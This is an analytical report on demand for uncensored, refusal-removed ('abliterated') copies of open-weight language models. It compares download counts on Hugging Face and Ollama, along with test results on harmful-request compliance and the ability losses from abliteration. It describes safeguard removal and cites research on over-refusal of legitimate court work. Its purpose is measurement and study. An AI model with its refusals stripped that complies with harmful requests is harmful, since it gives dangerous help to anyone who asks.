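Hugging Face's rules allow most uncensored models. The company's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes. When the company introduced the policy in 2023, *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasized the aim of protecting people's consent over what they see and how others portray them.

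ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, notes that Hugging Face can restrict models case by case, even if they don't clearly fall into a prohibited category. In practice, its moderators rely on reports from users, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The researchers found that 16.5% of the models on their list had a label warning that they were not for all audiences, though models with this label remain available.

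Enforcement can be narrow, as when Hugging Face removed a model in October 2026 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It was an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China. Another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 by the same uploader stayed on the site, and other accounts continued to offer models for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed one and not the others, and got no answer.

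Removing one large account can change a count considerably. Triangle104's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner deleted them. A repeat of the survey would find 936 fewer repositories, a drop of almost 8%, even if every one of those models were still available elsewhere. 10a Labs argues that most of them are, because other accounts hold copies, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 have a surviving equivalent.

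If an uploader republishes a deleted model under a new name, its download count restarts at zero, and a catalogue that keeps old entries would list the model twice.

Some of the use may move to other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a third of the models it studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Hugging Face totals exclude downloads from those sites, for both uncensored and official models.

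## Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: a model whose uncensored copy drew millions of downloads

The strongest evidence that uncensored versions can get more use than official ones comes from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. In mid-June, one uncensored GGUF copy had 2.72 million downloads over 30 days, compared with 1.02 million for the best-known ordinary GGUF copy. Uncensored copies made up about 59% of downloads across all GGUF copies with known counts. But Alibaba's own repositories, which don't use GGUF, had 14.1 million monthly downloads in late July, and including them lowers the uncensored share to about 14%.

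### The official model and its copies

Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a model with 35 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active at a time. This makes it faster than most models of its size, and a compressed version fits on a well-equipped home computer. LM Studio, a popular app for running models at home, lists a minimum of 20 GB of memory in its catalog entry for the model, *qwen3.6-35b-a3b*. Alibaba promotes the model mainly for coding, but it can also interpret images.

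Qwen's collection on Hugging Face includes two versions of the model, the main repository and an FP8 version that stores the weights at lower precision and is mostly useful on servers. Neither is in GGUF, so people who want that format have to get it from someone else. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers two unaltered GGUF copies. One is a plain conversion, and the other supports multi-token prediction (MTP), which produces text faster by drafting several tokens ahead. The leading uncensored copy, also in GGUF, comes from the account HauhauCS.

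Hugging Face's listings show only the current count, so earlier figures survive only in stored copies of its pages. The main ones are below.

| Version | Date stored (2026) | Downloads in 30 days | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading uncensored GGUF | May 25 | 1.32 million | not shown |
| Leading uncensored GGUF | June 12 | 3.06 million | 1,690 |
| Leading uncensored GGUF | June 12 and 13 | 2.39 million | 1,720 |
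| Leading uncensored GGUF | June 16 | 2.72 million | 1,870 |
| Leading uncensored GGUF | August 21 | 2.39 million | 3,490 |
| Unsloth's main GGUF | May 1 | 662,000 | 482 |
| Unsloth's main GGUF | June 16 | 1.02 million | 1,230 |
| Unsloth's MTP GGUF | June 12 | 929,000 | 493 |
| Official main repository | July 28 | 6.45 million | 2,400 |
| Official FP8 version | July 28 | 7.65 million | 317 |

### The share among GGUF copies

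The widest gap comes from comparing download counts taken six weeks apart. The uncensored copy had 3.06 million downloads in June, and Unsloth's main copy had 662,000 in a Hugging Face listing from May 1, which gives the uncensored copy 82% of the combined total. But downloads of Unsloth's copy grew by more than half in those six weeks.

On June 16, one listing showed 2.72 million downloads for the uncensored copy and another showed 1.02 million for Unsloth's. The uncensored copy therefore had 73% of the two copies' combined downloads.

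Unsloth's MTP copy should also count toward the official total. It had 929,000 downloads in a June 12 listing, and including them lowers the uncensored share to 58%.

Several smaller copies also have counts from around the same time. Six other uncensored GGUF copies had about 124,000 downloads between them, and two other ordinary ones had about 8,000. In millions, the share formula then gives:

2.84 / (2.84 + 1.96) = 59%

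With the other June counts for the leading copy, the result is 56% or 62%.

This calculation covers only 11 repositories. In late July, the page for ggml-org's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP GGUF*, another ordinary copy, showed 646 quantized copies of the model on Hugging Face. Some of those are not in GGUF and some may be uncensored, but the ordinary GGUF copies would need only about 890,000 downloads beyond those counted here to match the uncensored total.

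Most of the 646 probably have very few downloads. ggml-org's copy had only 1,238 in a month. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of the Hub's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

A few of the missing copies could matter, though. An account called bartowski publishes an ordinary GGUF version in at least ten levels of compression, according to a file list stored by Palo Alto Networks, but the list doesn't include download counts. LM Studio's catalog entry for the model showed 1.2 million downloads on July 12, without saying what period that covers. If it covers everything since April, adding about 410,000 downloads a month to the official side would leave the uncensored copies with 55% of downloads. If it covers a single month, they would have 47%.

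LM Studio can also fetch models directly from Hugging Face, so some of the 1.2 million may already be in the other counts. Uncensored copies seem to have had about half of this model's GGUF downloads in June, and probably a little more.

### The share across all formats

No stored listing from June covers the official repositories. The nearest in date is Qwen's collection page from July 28, which shows 6.45 million monthly downloads for the main version and 7.65 million for the FP8 version. For the leading uncensored copy, the count closest to that date is 2.39 million, from an August 21 listing.

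Set against the main repository alone, the uncensored copy has 27% of the downloads. Including FP8 reduces this to 14%. The fullest comparison also includes the other uncensored copies in every format, Unsloth's two GGUF copies and Unsloth's *NVFP4* version, a 4-bit copy with 213,000 downloads in July. In millions, that gives:

2.55 / (2.55 + 16.27) = 14%

The smaller copies barely change the result because the two official repositories have so many downloads. Using the highest uncensored count from June, 3.06 million, would raise the share to 17%.

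The official download figures in mid-June could have been quite different from those in late July. If they were half as high, the uncensored share in mid-June would have been about 24%, and if they were twice as high, about 9%. The uncensored copies would have been ahead only if the official repositories had fewer than about 710,000 monthly downloads combined in mid-June and then grew twentyfold in six weeks. That is very unlikely, since downloads of Unsloth's main copy rose by 54% over a similar period in the spring.

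The FP8 version is the most debatable part of the total. Its downloads probably come mostly from servers, which may download the model again every time they start. Without FP8, the uncensored share would be about 23%. But each server may also have many users, so excluding FP8 could remove more real users than duplicates.

The gap between 59% and 14% reflects two groups of users who mostly use different formats. About half of the GGUF downloads, which come mostly from home users, were of uncensored versions. Companies and researchers with servers mostly use other formats, where uncensored versions of this model are much less popular. The most downloaded uncensored copy in those formats with a known count had 17,800 downloads in a listing from May 31.

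Even so, 2.72 million downloads is a lot for any model. On the same day, Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct had 1.03 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 4.87 million.

### Whether the count is real

The download counts in the millions are monthly figures, not running totals. On May 25, the page for HauhauCS's uncensored copy showed 1,320,768 downloads for "last month". Later counts sometimes fell while likes rose, which would be very strange for a running total. The 30-day periods ending on June 16 and August 21 don't overlap, so if the counts are right, the copy had at least 5.1 million downloads by late August.

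Individual download counts may be unreliable. Two listings from June 12 differ by 670,000 downloads. One shows 3.06 million downloads and 1,690 likes, and the other, presumably later, shows 2.39 million downloads and 1,720 likes. A listing from the next day also shows 2.39 million downloads.

If the count fell because a burst of old downloads left the 30-day window, that burst would have been at least 670,000 downloads in about a day in mid-May, or half the count the page showed on May 25. Hugging Face may instead have corrected the number, since its all-time totals for several other models also fell that week because of a known fault.

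Download counts for ordinary copies can swing even more. Unsloth's GGUF copy of a different model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, had 2.56 million downloads in a listing from June 13. Three days later, Hugging Face showed 737,000. The copy gained only six likes in that time, so the missing 1.8 million downloads are unlikely to have come from people. If a script or a counting error can add that many downloads to an ordinary copy, it could do the same for an uncensored one.

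However, the uncensored copy's download count was above two million in two separate 30-day periods, one in June and one in August, so a single burst can't explain it. The copy also gained 1,620 likes in between. An automated process that ran all summer could produce the same downloads, but it would not explain the likes.

Counting GGUF files separately raises the figures in another way, because this model needs a second file to interpret images. ggml-org's copy includes one. An apparent re-upload reproduces the leading uncensored page's description, which tells users to download the second file if they want image input. Someone who downloads both files counts as two downloads. If everyone did, the 2.72 million downloads would represent 1.36 million visits.

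This overcount hardly affects the comparison among GGUF copies, because the ordinary ones are overcounted in the same way. It matters more in comparisons with Alibaba's repositories, which don't have it. Halving all the GGUF counts would lower the uncensored share across all formats from 14% to about 8%.

Repeated starts could inflate the download counts further. ggml-org recommends launching its copy with a command that names the Hugging Face repository, and the same command works for other GGUF copies. If the program contacts the site each time it starts, someone who starts it once a day adds 30 downloads a month. In the extreme case where all 2.72 million downloads came from such people, there would be about 91,000 users. The AI Wire also reports that coding agents are becoming a direct source of traffic to the Hub, so some requests may come from software setting up a model for its user.

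### Downloads compared with likes

Liking a model normally requires an account and a deliberate click. If scripts accounted for most of the uncensored copy's downloads, it should therefore have far more downloads per like than an ordinary copy of about the same age.

On June 16, the uncensored copy had about 1,450 monthly downloads per like, which falls between Unsloth's two ordinary copies, with about 830 for the main copy and 1,880 for the MTP copy. The uncensored copy's ratio is 1.75 times the main copy's, which could mean more automated downloads, or people trying more files each. The MTP copy may be newer, which would raise its ratio because likes accumulate over a model's life, while the download count covers only a month.

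If the main Unsloth copy has the normal ratio and everything above it is inflation, the uncensored copy would have had about 1.55 million real downloads in June, and uncensored copies as a group would have had 46% of GGUF downloads instead of 59%.

The likes support a similar conclusion. In mid-June, the uncensored copy had 52% of the likes among the three largest GGUF repositories with known counts. By August 21 it had 3,490 likes, more than the 2,400 Alibaba's main repository had in late July.

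These figures probably exaggerate the uncensored copy's popularity across all users, because a hobbyist who has found a model that answers everything has more reason to leave a like than an engineer who installs the official version on a company's servers. The official FP8 version had one like for every 24,000 downloads. Likes are therefore most useful as evidence about hobbyists, and they support the conclusion that many people really did choose this uncensored copy.

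### Why the other uncensored copies stayed small

Eleven other uncensored copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have download counts dated between May 31 and June 18. Together they had about 159,000 downloads, or 6% of the uncensored total. The median copy had 7,250.

The most popular of the eleven had 57,400 downloads in a June 12 listing and 72,700 in a June 23 listing. The leading copy had more than 30 times as many. A newly updated GGUF copy had 3,560 on June 18, and some copies in a June 4 listing had only a few hundred.

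An early start doesn't explain the leading copy's success. Another GGUF copy was on the site by April 16 but had only 9,970 downloads in the June 4 listing. The leading copy's most recent update is dated April 17.

The format doesn't explain it either, since six of the eleven were also in GGUF. The leading copy may refuse less or work better than its rivals, but download counts can't establish that.

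HauhauCS's reputation is a more likely explanation. The account had already published an uncensored copy of the previous model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had 1,390 likes by late May. One estimate from April 2026 put total downloads of the account's 22 models at more than 5 million a month. People who had used one of those models could go straight to the new one. Hugging Face also lets visitors sort models by popularity, so an early lead tends to grow.

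The download counts of later uploads fit this explanation. The apparent re-upload, which used the leading copy's description under a different name, had five downloads in the month before August 16. A repackaged version of a different uncensored copy had 77 in the month before August 24. These copies should have had more downloads if people mainly wanted any version that refused less and picked one more or less at random.

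Ordinary copies from small publishers also get few downloads. The three with known counts had between about 1,200 and 4,600. Most people downloading either kind of copy choose a publisher they already know, but uncensored copies have one dominant publisher while ordinary copies have several.

The result for this model therefore depends heavily on one repository. Without it, the uncensored share of GGUF downloads would be about 6%. If Hugging Face removed the repository, many of its users would presumably move to another uncensored copy, but others might settle for an ordinary one.

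It also means that neither the typical uncensored copy nor the most downloaded one is a good guide to total demand. Someone who looked at a random uncensored copy of this model would conclude that almost nobody wanted one, while someone who looked only at the most downloaded copy might expect every popular official release to have an uncensored rival with millions of downloads.

### The publisher's total and the wider market

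In the 2025 survey, all the uncensored repositories together averaged about 1.3 million downloads a month. The estimate of 5 million a month for HauhauCS alone in April 2026 is nearly four times that.

Downloads of official models also grew quickly. Lambert and Brand's figures suggest that the prominent models they track gained about 1.2 billion downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 200 million a month. Five million downloads is about 2.4% of that monthly gain.

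This is close to 2.6%, the best single estimate for all uncensored models in the 2025 survey. Other accounts also publish uncensored models, so uncensored models' overall share of current downloads was probably higher in spring 2026 than in the survey. The comparison is as rough as the one for the survey, but even if all other publishers of uncensored models together had three times as many downloads as HauhauCS, the total would be 20 million a month, or 9%.

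### How quickly users move to the next release

Downloads of the older Qwen3.5 copy from the same publisher fell from 796,000 in a May 26 listing to 205,000 in one from June 11 and 150,000 in one from June 14. Over the same few weeks, downloads of the Qwen3.6 copy roughly doubled.

Downloads fell from an average of at least 37,000 a day to about 7,000 around May 12, roughly four weeks after the Qwen3.6 copy appeared. The two 30-day counts overlap, and the June 11 count of 205,000 includes every download since about May 12. So at most 205,000 of the earlier 796,000 downloads came after that date, and at least 591,000 came in the 16 days before it.

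Some of the earlier downloads may have come from an automated burst, like the one that seems to have affected Unsloth's coding model. But the Qwen3.5 copy had also almost stopped gaining likes. It gained about 40 between May 26 and June 14, while the Qwen3.6 copy gained about 150 in the three days after June 13.

Downloads of ordinary GGUF copies of the older model may have fallen in the same way. Mixpeek's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a page on a software vendor's site, showed 161,000 monthly downloads for Unsloth's version in late July, slightly more than the uncensored copy had in mid-June. There is no earlier count for Unsloth's version, so it isn't clear whether its downloads fell faster or more slowly than the uncensored copy's.

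Some official releases keep their users for much longer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out in September 2024 and still had 8.79 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face in June 2026. Companies often build a model into their software and have little reason to replace it while it works, whereas a hobbyist can switch in an evening. An uncensored copy can therefore get more downloads than an ordinary one for a few months but still account for much less of the model's lifetime use.

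## Gemma 4 E4B: the most downloaded uncensored copy was among the worst

An uncensored model can get many downloads even if its users are unhappy with it. Google released Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, in spring 2026. In July 2026, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compared 23 altered versions with the official release. The most downloaded version scored about 21 percentage points lower than the official release on a school mathematics test and still didn't comply with 28% of harmful test requests. Ten others complied with more than 90% of those requests and did as well as the official release in mathematics.

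### How the versions performed

Abliterlitics is an open-source project that examines models whose refusals someone has tried to remove. The project selected the 23 versions by popularity and recency, then gave each one standard ability tests and 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The language model GLM-5.2 graded the answers.

| Version | HarmBench requests complied with | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Resisting popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
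|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's official release | 30.8% | 87.0% | 44.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |
| Most downloaded of the 23 | 72.0% | 66.0% | 32.4% | 71.5% | 28.2% |
| Advertised as uncensored, but no more compliant | 30.8% | 87.2% | 44.2% | 84.5% | 39.2% |
| Ten versions with over 90% compliance and no loss in mathematics | 91.0–100% | 87.1–88.7% | 41.9–44.3% | 81.5–86.0% | 31.6–37.6% |

The MMLU-Pro scores are low for every version because the models had to answer without reasoning first, so only the differences between rows matter.

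The official model's 30.8% compliance rate overstates how permissive it is, because it complied with all 100 requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the total. It complied with only 23 of the other 300 requests (8%), while the most downloaded uncensored version complied with 191 (64%).

Abliterlitics counts that version's 112 failures to comply as refusals. But 24 of the version's answers were blank and another 39 ran until they hit the length limit, so in some of the 112 cases the model probably malfunctioned rather than refused.

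The 23 versions complied with 78% of the requests on average, close to the 80.0% that Sokhansanj found for altered models in the 2025 survey. Compliance varied widely between versions, and the most popular one was below average.

### How far ahead the leading version was

The most downloaded version, from an account called OBLITERATUS, had been downloaded 796,331 times since its release, about 14 times as many as the next of the 23, which had 55,337 downloads. Abliterlitics puts the ratio at 36 to 1, which would require a runner-up with about 22,000 downloads. That runner-up could be the next version altered to refuse less. The maker of the version with 55,337 downloads instead trained it on examples of reasoning from Anthropic's Claude, and it complied with only 40% of the requests.

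Even the ratio of 14 exaggerates the lead, because it compares repositories rather than versions. The leading repository contains GGUF files as well as the ordinary format, whereas some other makers publish GGUF files separately. A GGUF copy of another tested version had 97,000 downloads by mid-May, according to the software vendor PromptLayer's page *gemma-4-E4B-it-uncensored-GGUF*. The leader therefore had at most about eight times as many downloads as that version.

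The most downloaded copy that Abliterlitics tested may not have been the most downloaded uncensored copy of Gemma 4 E4B. Abliterlitics didn't test the one from HauhauCS, which also publishes the leading uncensored copy of Qwen3.6. The HauhauCS copy of Gemma had 620,000 monthly downloads in a June 12 listing by the user looolin and 478,000 in a Hugging Face listing from June 18. The most downloaded tested copy had 244,000 a month in late July, according to Mixpeek's *gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED*. Nobody has published comparable test results for the HauhauCS copy, so it could be much better than the most downloaded one tested.

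Both the leading tested version and the HauhauCS copy have far fewer downloads than the official release. On July 27, Google's *Gemma 4* collection showed 5.65 million monthly downloads for the official model, about 23 times the leading tested version's monthly count and seven times its total since April. In June, Hugging Face's *gemma 4* listing showed 5.70 million for the official model, about nine times the count for the HauhauCS copy that week.

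A rough share for June can combine the two uncensored copies, using the July count for the OBLITERATUS one. The official side can include an ordinary GGUF copy that had 141,000 downloads on April 30, according to ggml-org's *Gemma 4* collection. In millions:

0.86 / (0.86 + 5.84) = 13%

Using the lower June count for the HauhauCS copy gives a share of 11%. Either result is close to the 14% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B across all formats. But the calculation leaves out smaller uncensored copies and ordinary copies from large publishers such as Unsloth, so it undercounts both groups. The ggml-org count is too old and covers too little of the market to give a share among GGUF copies alone.

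### Publicity and later downloads

Abliterlitics attributes the leading version's popularity to publicity. The publisher promoted it as largely the work of an AI agent, and Pliny the Prompter, a jailbreaker with a large online following, helped publicize it. At least two rival copies were available by April 6, and the leading version's repository dates from April 15, so an early start doesn't explain its lead.

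Most of the downloads, however, came after the first wave of attention. About a month after release, PromptLayer's *gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED* had 227,000 downloads. About 569,000 more came later, and the monthly rate was slightly higher in late July than at the start.

The version's likes grew more slowly than its downloads, rising from 605 after the first month to 734 by the end of July. It received one like for every 375 downloads in the first month and one for every 4,400 afterwards. Some decline is normal, since a model's most enthusiastic users tend to find it early, but a drop this large suggests that many of the later downloads came from software that fetched the files repeatedly, or from people who picked a popular model and weren't impressed.

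Publicity can also keep bringing in downloads after the news has passed, because an early lead moves a version up Hugging Face's popularity rankings. People who find it there can't easily tell that it does worse in mathematics than most of the versions below it.

### A download can be a failed trial

A model's download count rises when someone tries it and doesn't fall when they delete it. If 100 people each download four uncensored copies of a model, and half of them then go back to the official release they already had, the uncensored copies gain 400 downloads but keep only 50 users.

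Failed trials probably inflate the download count more for uncensored versions than for official models, though people delete official models too. Everyone who downloads the official Gemma gets the same model, but an uncensored version may work well, make many more mistakes, or refuse as often as the official model, so a person may have to try several. No public data shows how long people keep either kind.

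### Labels that don't match behavior

One of the 23 versions complied with 123 of the 400 requests, the same number as Google's own model, although its publisher claims it is derived from an uncensored model. Its weights differ from the official ones, but the changes had no measurable effect on how often it refused. An analyst who sorted models by label would count all its downloads as demand for fewer refusals, which the people who downloaded it may well have wanted but didn't get.

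The leading version's label is more subtly misleading. Featherless' *gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED* (2026), the hosting company's page for the model, advertises "0% hard refusal". The company's page for a re-upload, *gemma 4 E4B it OBLITERATED*, makes the same claim but adds that about 28% of answers may change the subject. Both statements could be true, because a model that changes the subject hasn't openly refused, but the user still doesn't get an answer. The 28% matches the share of HarmBench requests the model failed to comply with, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

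Publishers' technical figures are no easier to compare. Many publishers report how far their version's word choices have shifted from the original's on harmless requests. Abliterlitics remeasured this shift for ten versions and found that one was 89 times larger than its publisher had reported, while the other nine were about 3 to 33 times smaller. The differences probably arise mainly because publishers use different test questions and formulas, but a visitor who compared the published figures would often choose the wrong version.

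Models accurately labeled as uncensored can still differ widely in how many requests they refuse. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a study of models that refuse legitimate court work, tested two abliterated versions of the same Llama model on HarmBench. The original model complied with 14.5% of the requests, the researchers' own abliterated version with 55.5%, and a publicly available one with 82.5%.

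### What altering a model costs

The most downloaded uncensored copy of Gemma 4 E4B is unusually badly damaged. Tests of other altered models mostly show small losses in general ability and larger losses in specific areas.

One such test compared huihui-ai's altered copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which had about 216,000 downloads, with the official release on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the score fell only from 84.4% to 83.8%. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions whose popular answers are false, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, it fell from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another.

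The court researchers found the same pattern in their own altered model. Its scores on MMLU and two other tests moved by at most one point, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. The ten Gemma versions that kept their mathematics scores also lost 2 to 8 points on TruthfulQA. It isn't clear why. The training that teaches a model to refuse may also teach it to contradict people, or the alteration may make the model more agreeable.

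A model's task performance can fall further as more of its refusals are removed. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in EdgeRunner 20B, a model for military users based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers raised its answer rate to that of the best general-purpose models, task performance fell by 1% to 4%. When they got it to answer 93% of their test questions, performance fell by 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones.

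The losses were also uneven. At one intermediate setting, the model's score on a combat medicine test barely changed, while its score on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16.2%. The researchers found no clear pattern in the new mistakes. Someone who tried the model on a few medical questions could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

Some side effects don't appear in ability tests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether altered models make different decisions on tasks they have no reason to refuse. It compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with huihui-ai's altered copy of each. Every model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. The four models received identical reports for 18 weeks and made each prediction five times,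 for 21,600 decisions in total.

The official models never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Yet the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than the official Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The market's rise during most of the 18 weeks can't explain the difference, because the official and altered models received the same reports and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

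Stated confidence fell by 0.8 points in the altered Gemma and rose by 10.9 points in the altered Qwen. Both altered models used fewer words that express uncertainty when they criticized their own predictions. All four models were bad at predicting stock prices.

Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes that result his strongest. A second prediction, that the altered models would report very low confidence less often, failed because almost no answers from any model reported confidence that low. The study covers one task in Polish and one maker's alterations, so it doesn't establish that uncensored models are more optimistic in general. Fafuła notes that the models may simply have become more positive or agreeable, which would also fit the lower TruthfulQA scores.

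He also had to discard his first run of the altered Gemma because its repository included an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions. Abliterlitics found that seven of the Gemma versions were packaged without some of the original weights, which it restored before testing. People who download these copies may therefore have problems that don't show up in the published scores.

### Whether quality explains the small share

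The ten good Gemma versions are strong evidence that altering a model doesn't always make it much worse, so unavoidable damage probably isn't enough to explain why most people stay with official releases. Their MMLU-Pro scores were at most about two points below the official model's. Their mathematics scores were slightly higher, but probably by chance, since two versions with identical weights scored about half a point apart. Their loss of a few points on TruthfulQA is real but hard to notice in conversation.

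All 23 versions were free for anyone to download, but the most downloaded was one of the most damaged, so people were evidently not choosing mainly for quality.

Quality could still matter indirectly, because users can't easily tell in advance which versions are good. A company that has tested an official model would have to test an altered copy again, and Fafuła's results show that checking for refusals and wrong answers wouldn't be enough. This gives businesses a good reason to stay with the official release, but it matters much less to hobbyists. Even a perfect uncensored copy would offer little benefit to someone who rarely gets a refusal.

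## Ollama and LM Studio: what people install on their own computers

People who run models at home are the group most likely to prefer uncensored versions, since they choose their own software and usually don't need anyone's approval. Ollama publishes the best figures on what they install. For 13 well-known models, the official entries on Ollama had about 280 million pulls (downloads) in spring 2026, and the leading abliterated versions had 1.5 million, or 0.5% as many. Much of that gap comes from where Ollama lists the models. Uncensored models in Ollama's own catalogue have done far better, although they still had only about 2% of the catalogue's pulls in September 2025.

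### How the two programs offer models

A beginner installs a model with Ollama by typing a short command such as "ollama run gemma4", which downloads Google's Gemma 4 and starts a chat. The user doesn't have to choose a size or level of compression, because each model has a default version. Ollama's *gemma4* page listed 51 versions around early November 2026, and the short command downloads E4B.

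Official releases usually enter this catalogue quickly. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* that Qwen3 was available in Ollama on its release day because Alibaba had worked with the makers of most such programs beforehand. Google names Ollama as one of three places to get Gemma 4.

Anyone else can upload a model, but the command to install it must include the uploader's account name. Ollama leaves these community uploads out of its default list of models, so users have to search for them or follow a link from another site. They are almost as easy to install as the listed models.

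LM Studio also has a catalogue. The entry for Gemma 4 E4B lists the model's memory requirement, capabilities and recommended settings.

### What the counts include

Ollama shows one running total for each model, labeled "Pulls" in lists and "Downloads" on the model's own page, and doesn't define either term. The total covers every version of a model, so the 29.9 million shown on the *qwen3:8b* page is the total for all eight sizes of Qwen3, not just the 8B model.

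Some pulls don't put a model on anyone's computer, because Ollama also runs models on its own servers. Its catalogue offers the Chinese model GLM-5 only in that form, yet GLM-5 had 1.3 million pulls by May 2026. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 also have cloud versions, which inflate their official totals, but Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 have none.

LM Studio's entry for Gemma 4 E4B had 7 million downloads in June 2026. Its entry for a larger version, *gemma-4-26b-a4b*, which needs 17 GB of memory, had 748,400 in July. LM Studio has no comparable public count for an uncensored model, so the comparison has to use Ollama's counts.

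### Official entries and abliterated uploads

The account huihui-ai, whose models many people copy on Hugging Face, is also a major source of abliterated models on Ollama. Its *qwen3-abliterated* had 188,600 pulls in June 2026. In mid-April, its version of Llama 3.3 had 31,800 and its version of Gemma 4 had 26,900. The table compares the count for each of its main uploads with the official model's count closest in date.

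| Model | Official pulls | Abliterated pulls | Official pulls for each abliterated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 68.5 million (May) | 39,800 (April) | 1,720 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29.5 million (May) | 54,700 (June) | 539 |
| Gemma 3 | 36.5 million (May) | 85,400 (May) | 427 |
| gpt-oss | 9.5 million (May) | 37,800 (April) | 251 |
| Qwen3 | 29.9 million (May) | 188,600 (June) | 159 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 million (May) | 672,800 (April) | 126 |
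| Gemma 4 | 3.4 million (April) | 26,900 (April) | 126 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.8 million (May) | 31,800 (April) | 119 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.3 million (April) | 135,600 (April) | 46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.7 million (April) | 73,500 (April) | 37 |
| QwQ | 2.2 million (May) | 70,500 (April) | 31 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1.2 million (April) | 52,100 (April) | 23 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 498,200 (May) | 44,100 (April) | 11 |

Comparing pull counts from different dates distorts the ratio most for new models. Gemma 4's official entry had 28.5 million pulls by November, more than 1,000 times the 27,000 that *gemma-4-abliterated* had in April. Counts from the same week give a ratio of 126.

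Other people also upload abliterated models to Ollama, so the table undercounts pulls of uncensored versions. But even if their Qwen3 versions together had as many pulls as huihui-ai's, the official version would still lead by about 79 to 1.

### Uncensored models in the catalogue

Ollama's own catalogue includes at least a dozen uncensored models. Eight belong to the Dolphin family, which the programmer Eric Hartford started, and most of the rest are Llama derivatives from 2023. In early May 2026, these twelve had a combined 17.5 million pulls (downloads). Huihui-ai's nearly 100 entries had about 1.8 million in mid-April, although many are based on much newer and more capable models.

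Ollama itself once promoted some uncensored models. In *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023), the company recommended several and gave the command for each. Its introductory documentation still included Llama 2 Uncensored in a short list of example models the following year (Ollama, 2024).

One Dolphin model is available both in the catalogue and as a community upload. The catalogue version, Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3*, had 942,600 pulls when its page was stored. A copy of the 8B model uploaded by the user mannix had 1,826. Comparing the two exaggerates the effect of being in the catalogue, since nobody who had found the model there needed a second copy. Pull counts for a model that exists only as a community upload aren't reduced in this way.

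Dolphin 3 is a better test because its makers already try to reduce refusals. Huihui-ai altered it further to remove the remaining ones, and the result, *dolphin3-abliterated:8b*, had 39,700 pulls in June. Dolphin 3 itself had 3.8 million in May, a ratio of 96 to 1, not far below the ratios for Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. If those ratios mainly reflected a preference for models that refuse, Dolphin's should have been much smaller. Placement is a more likely explanation for most of the gap, though the catalogue doesn't describe Dolphin 3 as uncensored, and some of its users may have wanted a general chatbot.

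Comparing catalogue entries with each other removes most of this advantage. The counts below come from Ollama's list in about September 2025.

| Uncensored entry | Pulls | Official entry | Pulls | Uncensored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin Mixtral | 638,100 | Mixtral | 1.3 million | 33% |
| Dolphin Phi | 314,200 | Phi-2 | 706,300 | 31% |
| Llama 2 Uncensored | 1.3 million | Llama 2 | 4.0 million | 25% |
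| Dolphin Llama 3 | 428,100 | Llama 3 | 10.9 million | 3.8% |
| Dolphin 3 | 2.7 million | Llama 3.1 | 102.2 million | 2.6% |
| Dolphin Mistral | 393,100 | Mistral 7B | 19.1 million | 2.0% |

The six uncensored entries had 4.0% of the combined pulls, about seven times the share of the abliterated uploads. In the best cases, their share was a quarter to a third. Some of that success has little to do with refusals. Microsoft released Phi-2 without training it to hold a conversation, so Dolphin Phi may have attracted people who just wanted a small chatbot.

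Being listed in the catalogue doesn't guarantee popularity either. One listed model, R1-1776, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity retrained to give what it calls unbiased and factual answers. It had 401,200 pulls in May, fewer than huihui-ai's abliterated DeepSeek-R1 had in April. R1-1776 comes only in sizes of 70 billion parameters and up, too large for most home computers, while the abliterated version starts at 1.5 billion.

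In the September list, the twelve uncensored models had 6.4 million of the roughly 385 million pulls for all the catalogue's language models, or about 1.7%. Adding every pull that huihui-ai's models had received by the following April raises this to about 2%. That is close to the 2.6% estimated from Hugging Face downloads for the same month, even though the two sites count differently and offer different models.

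### Automated pulls

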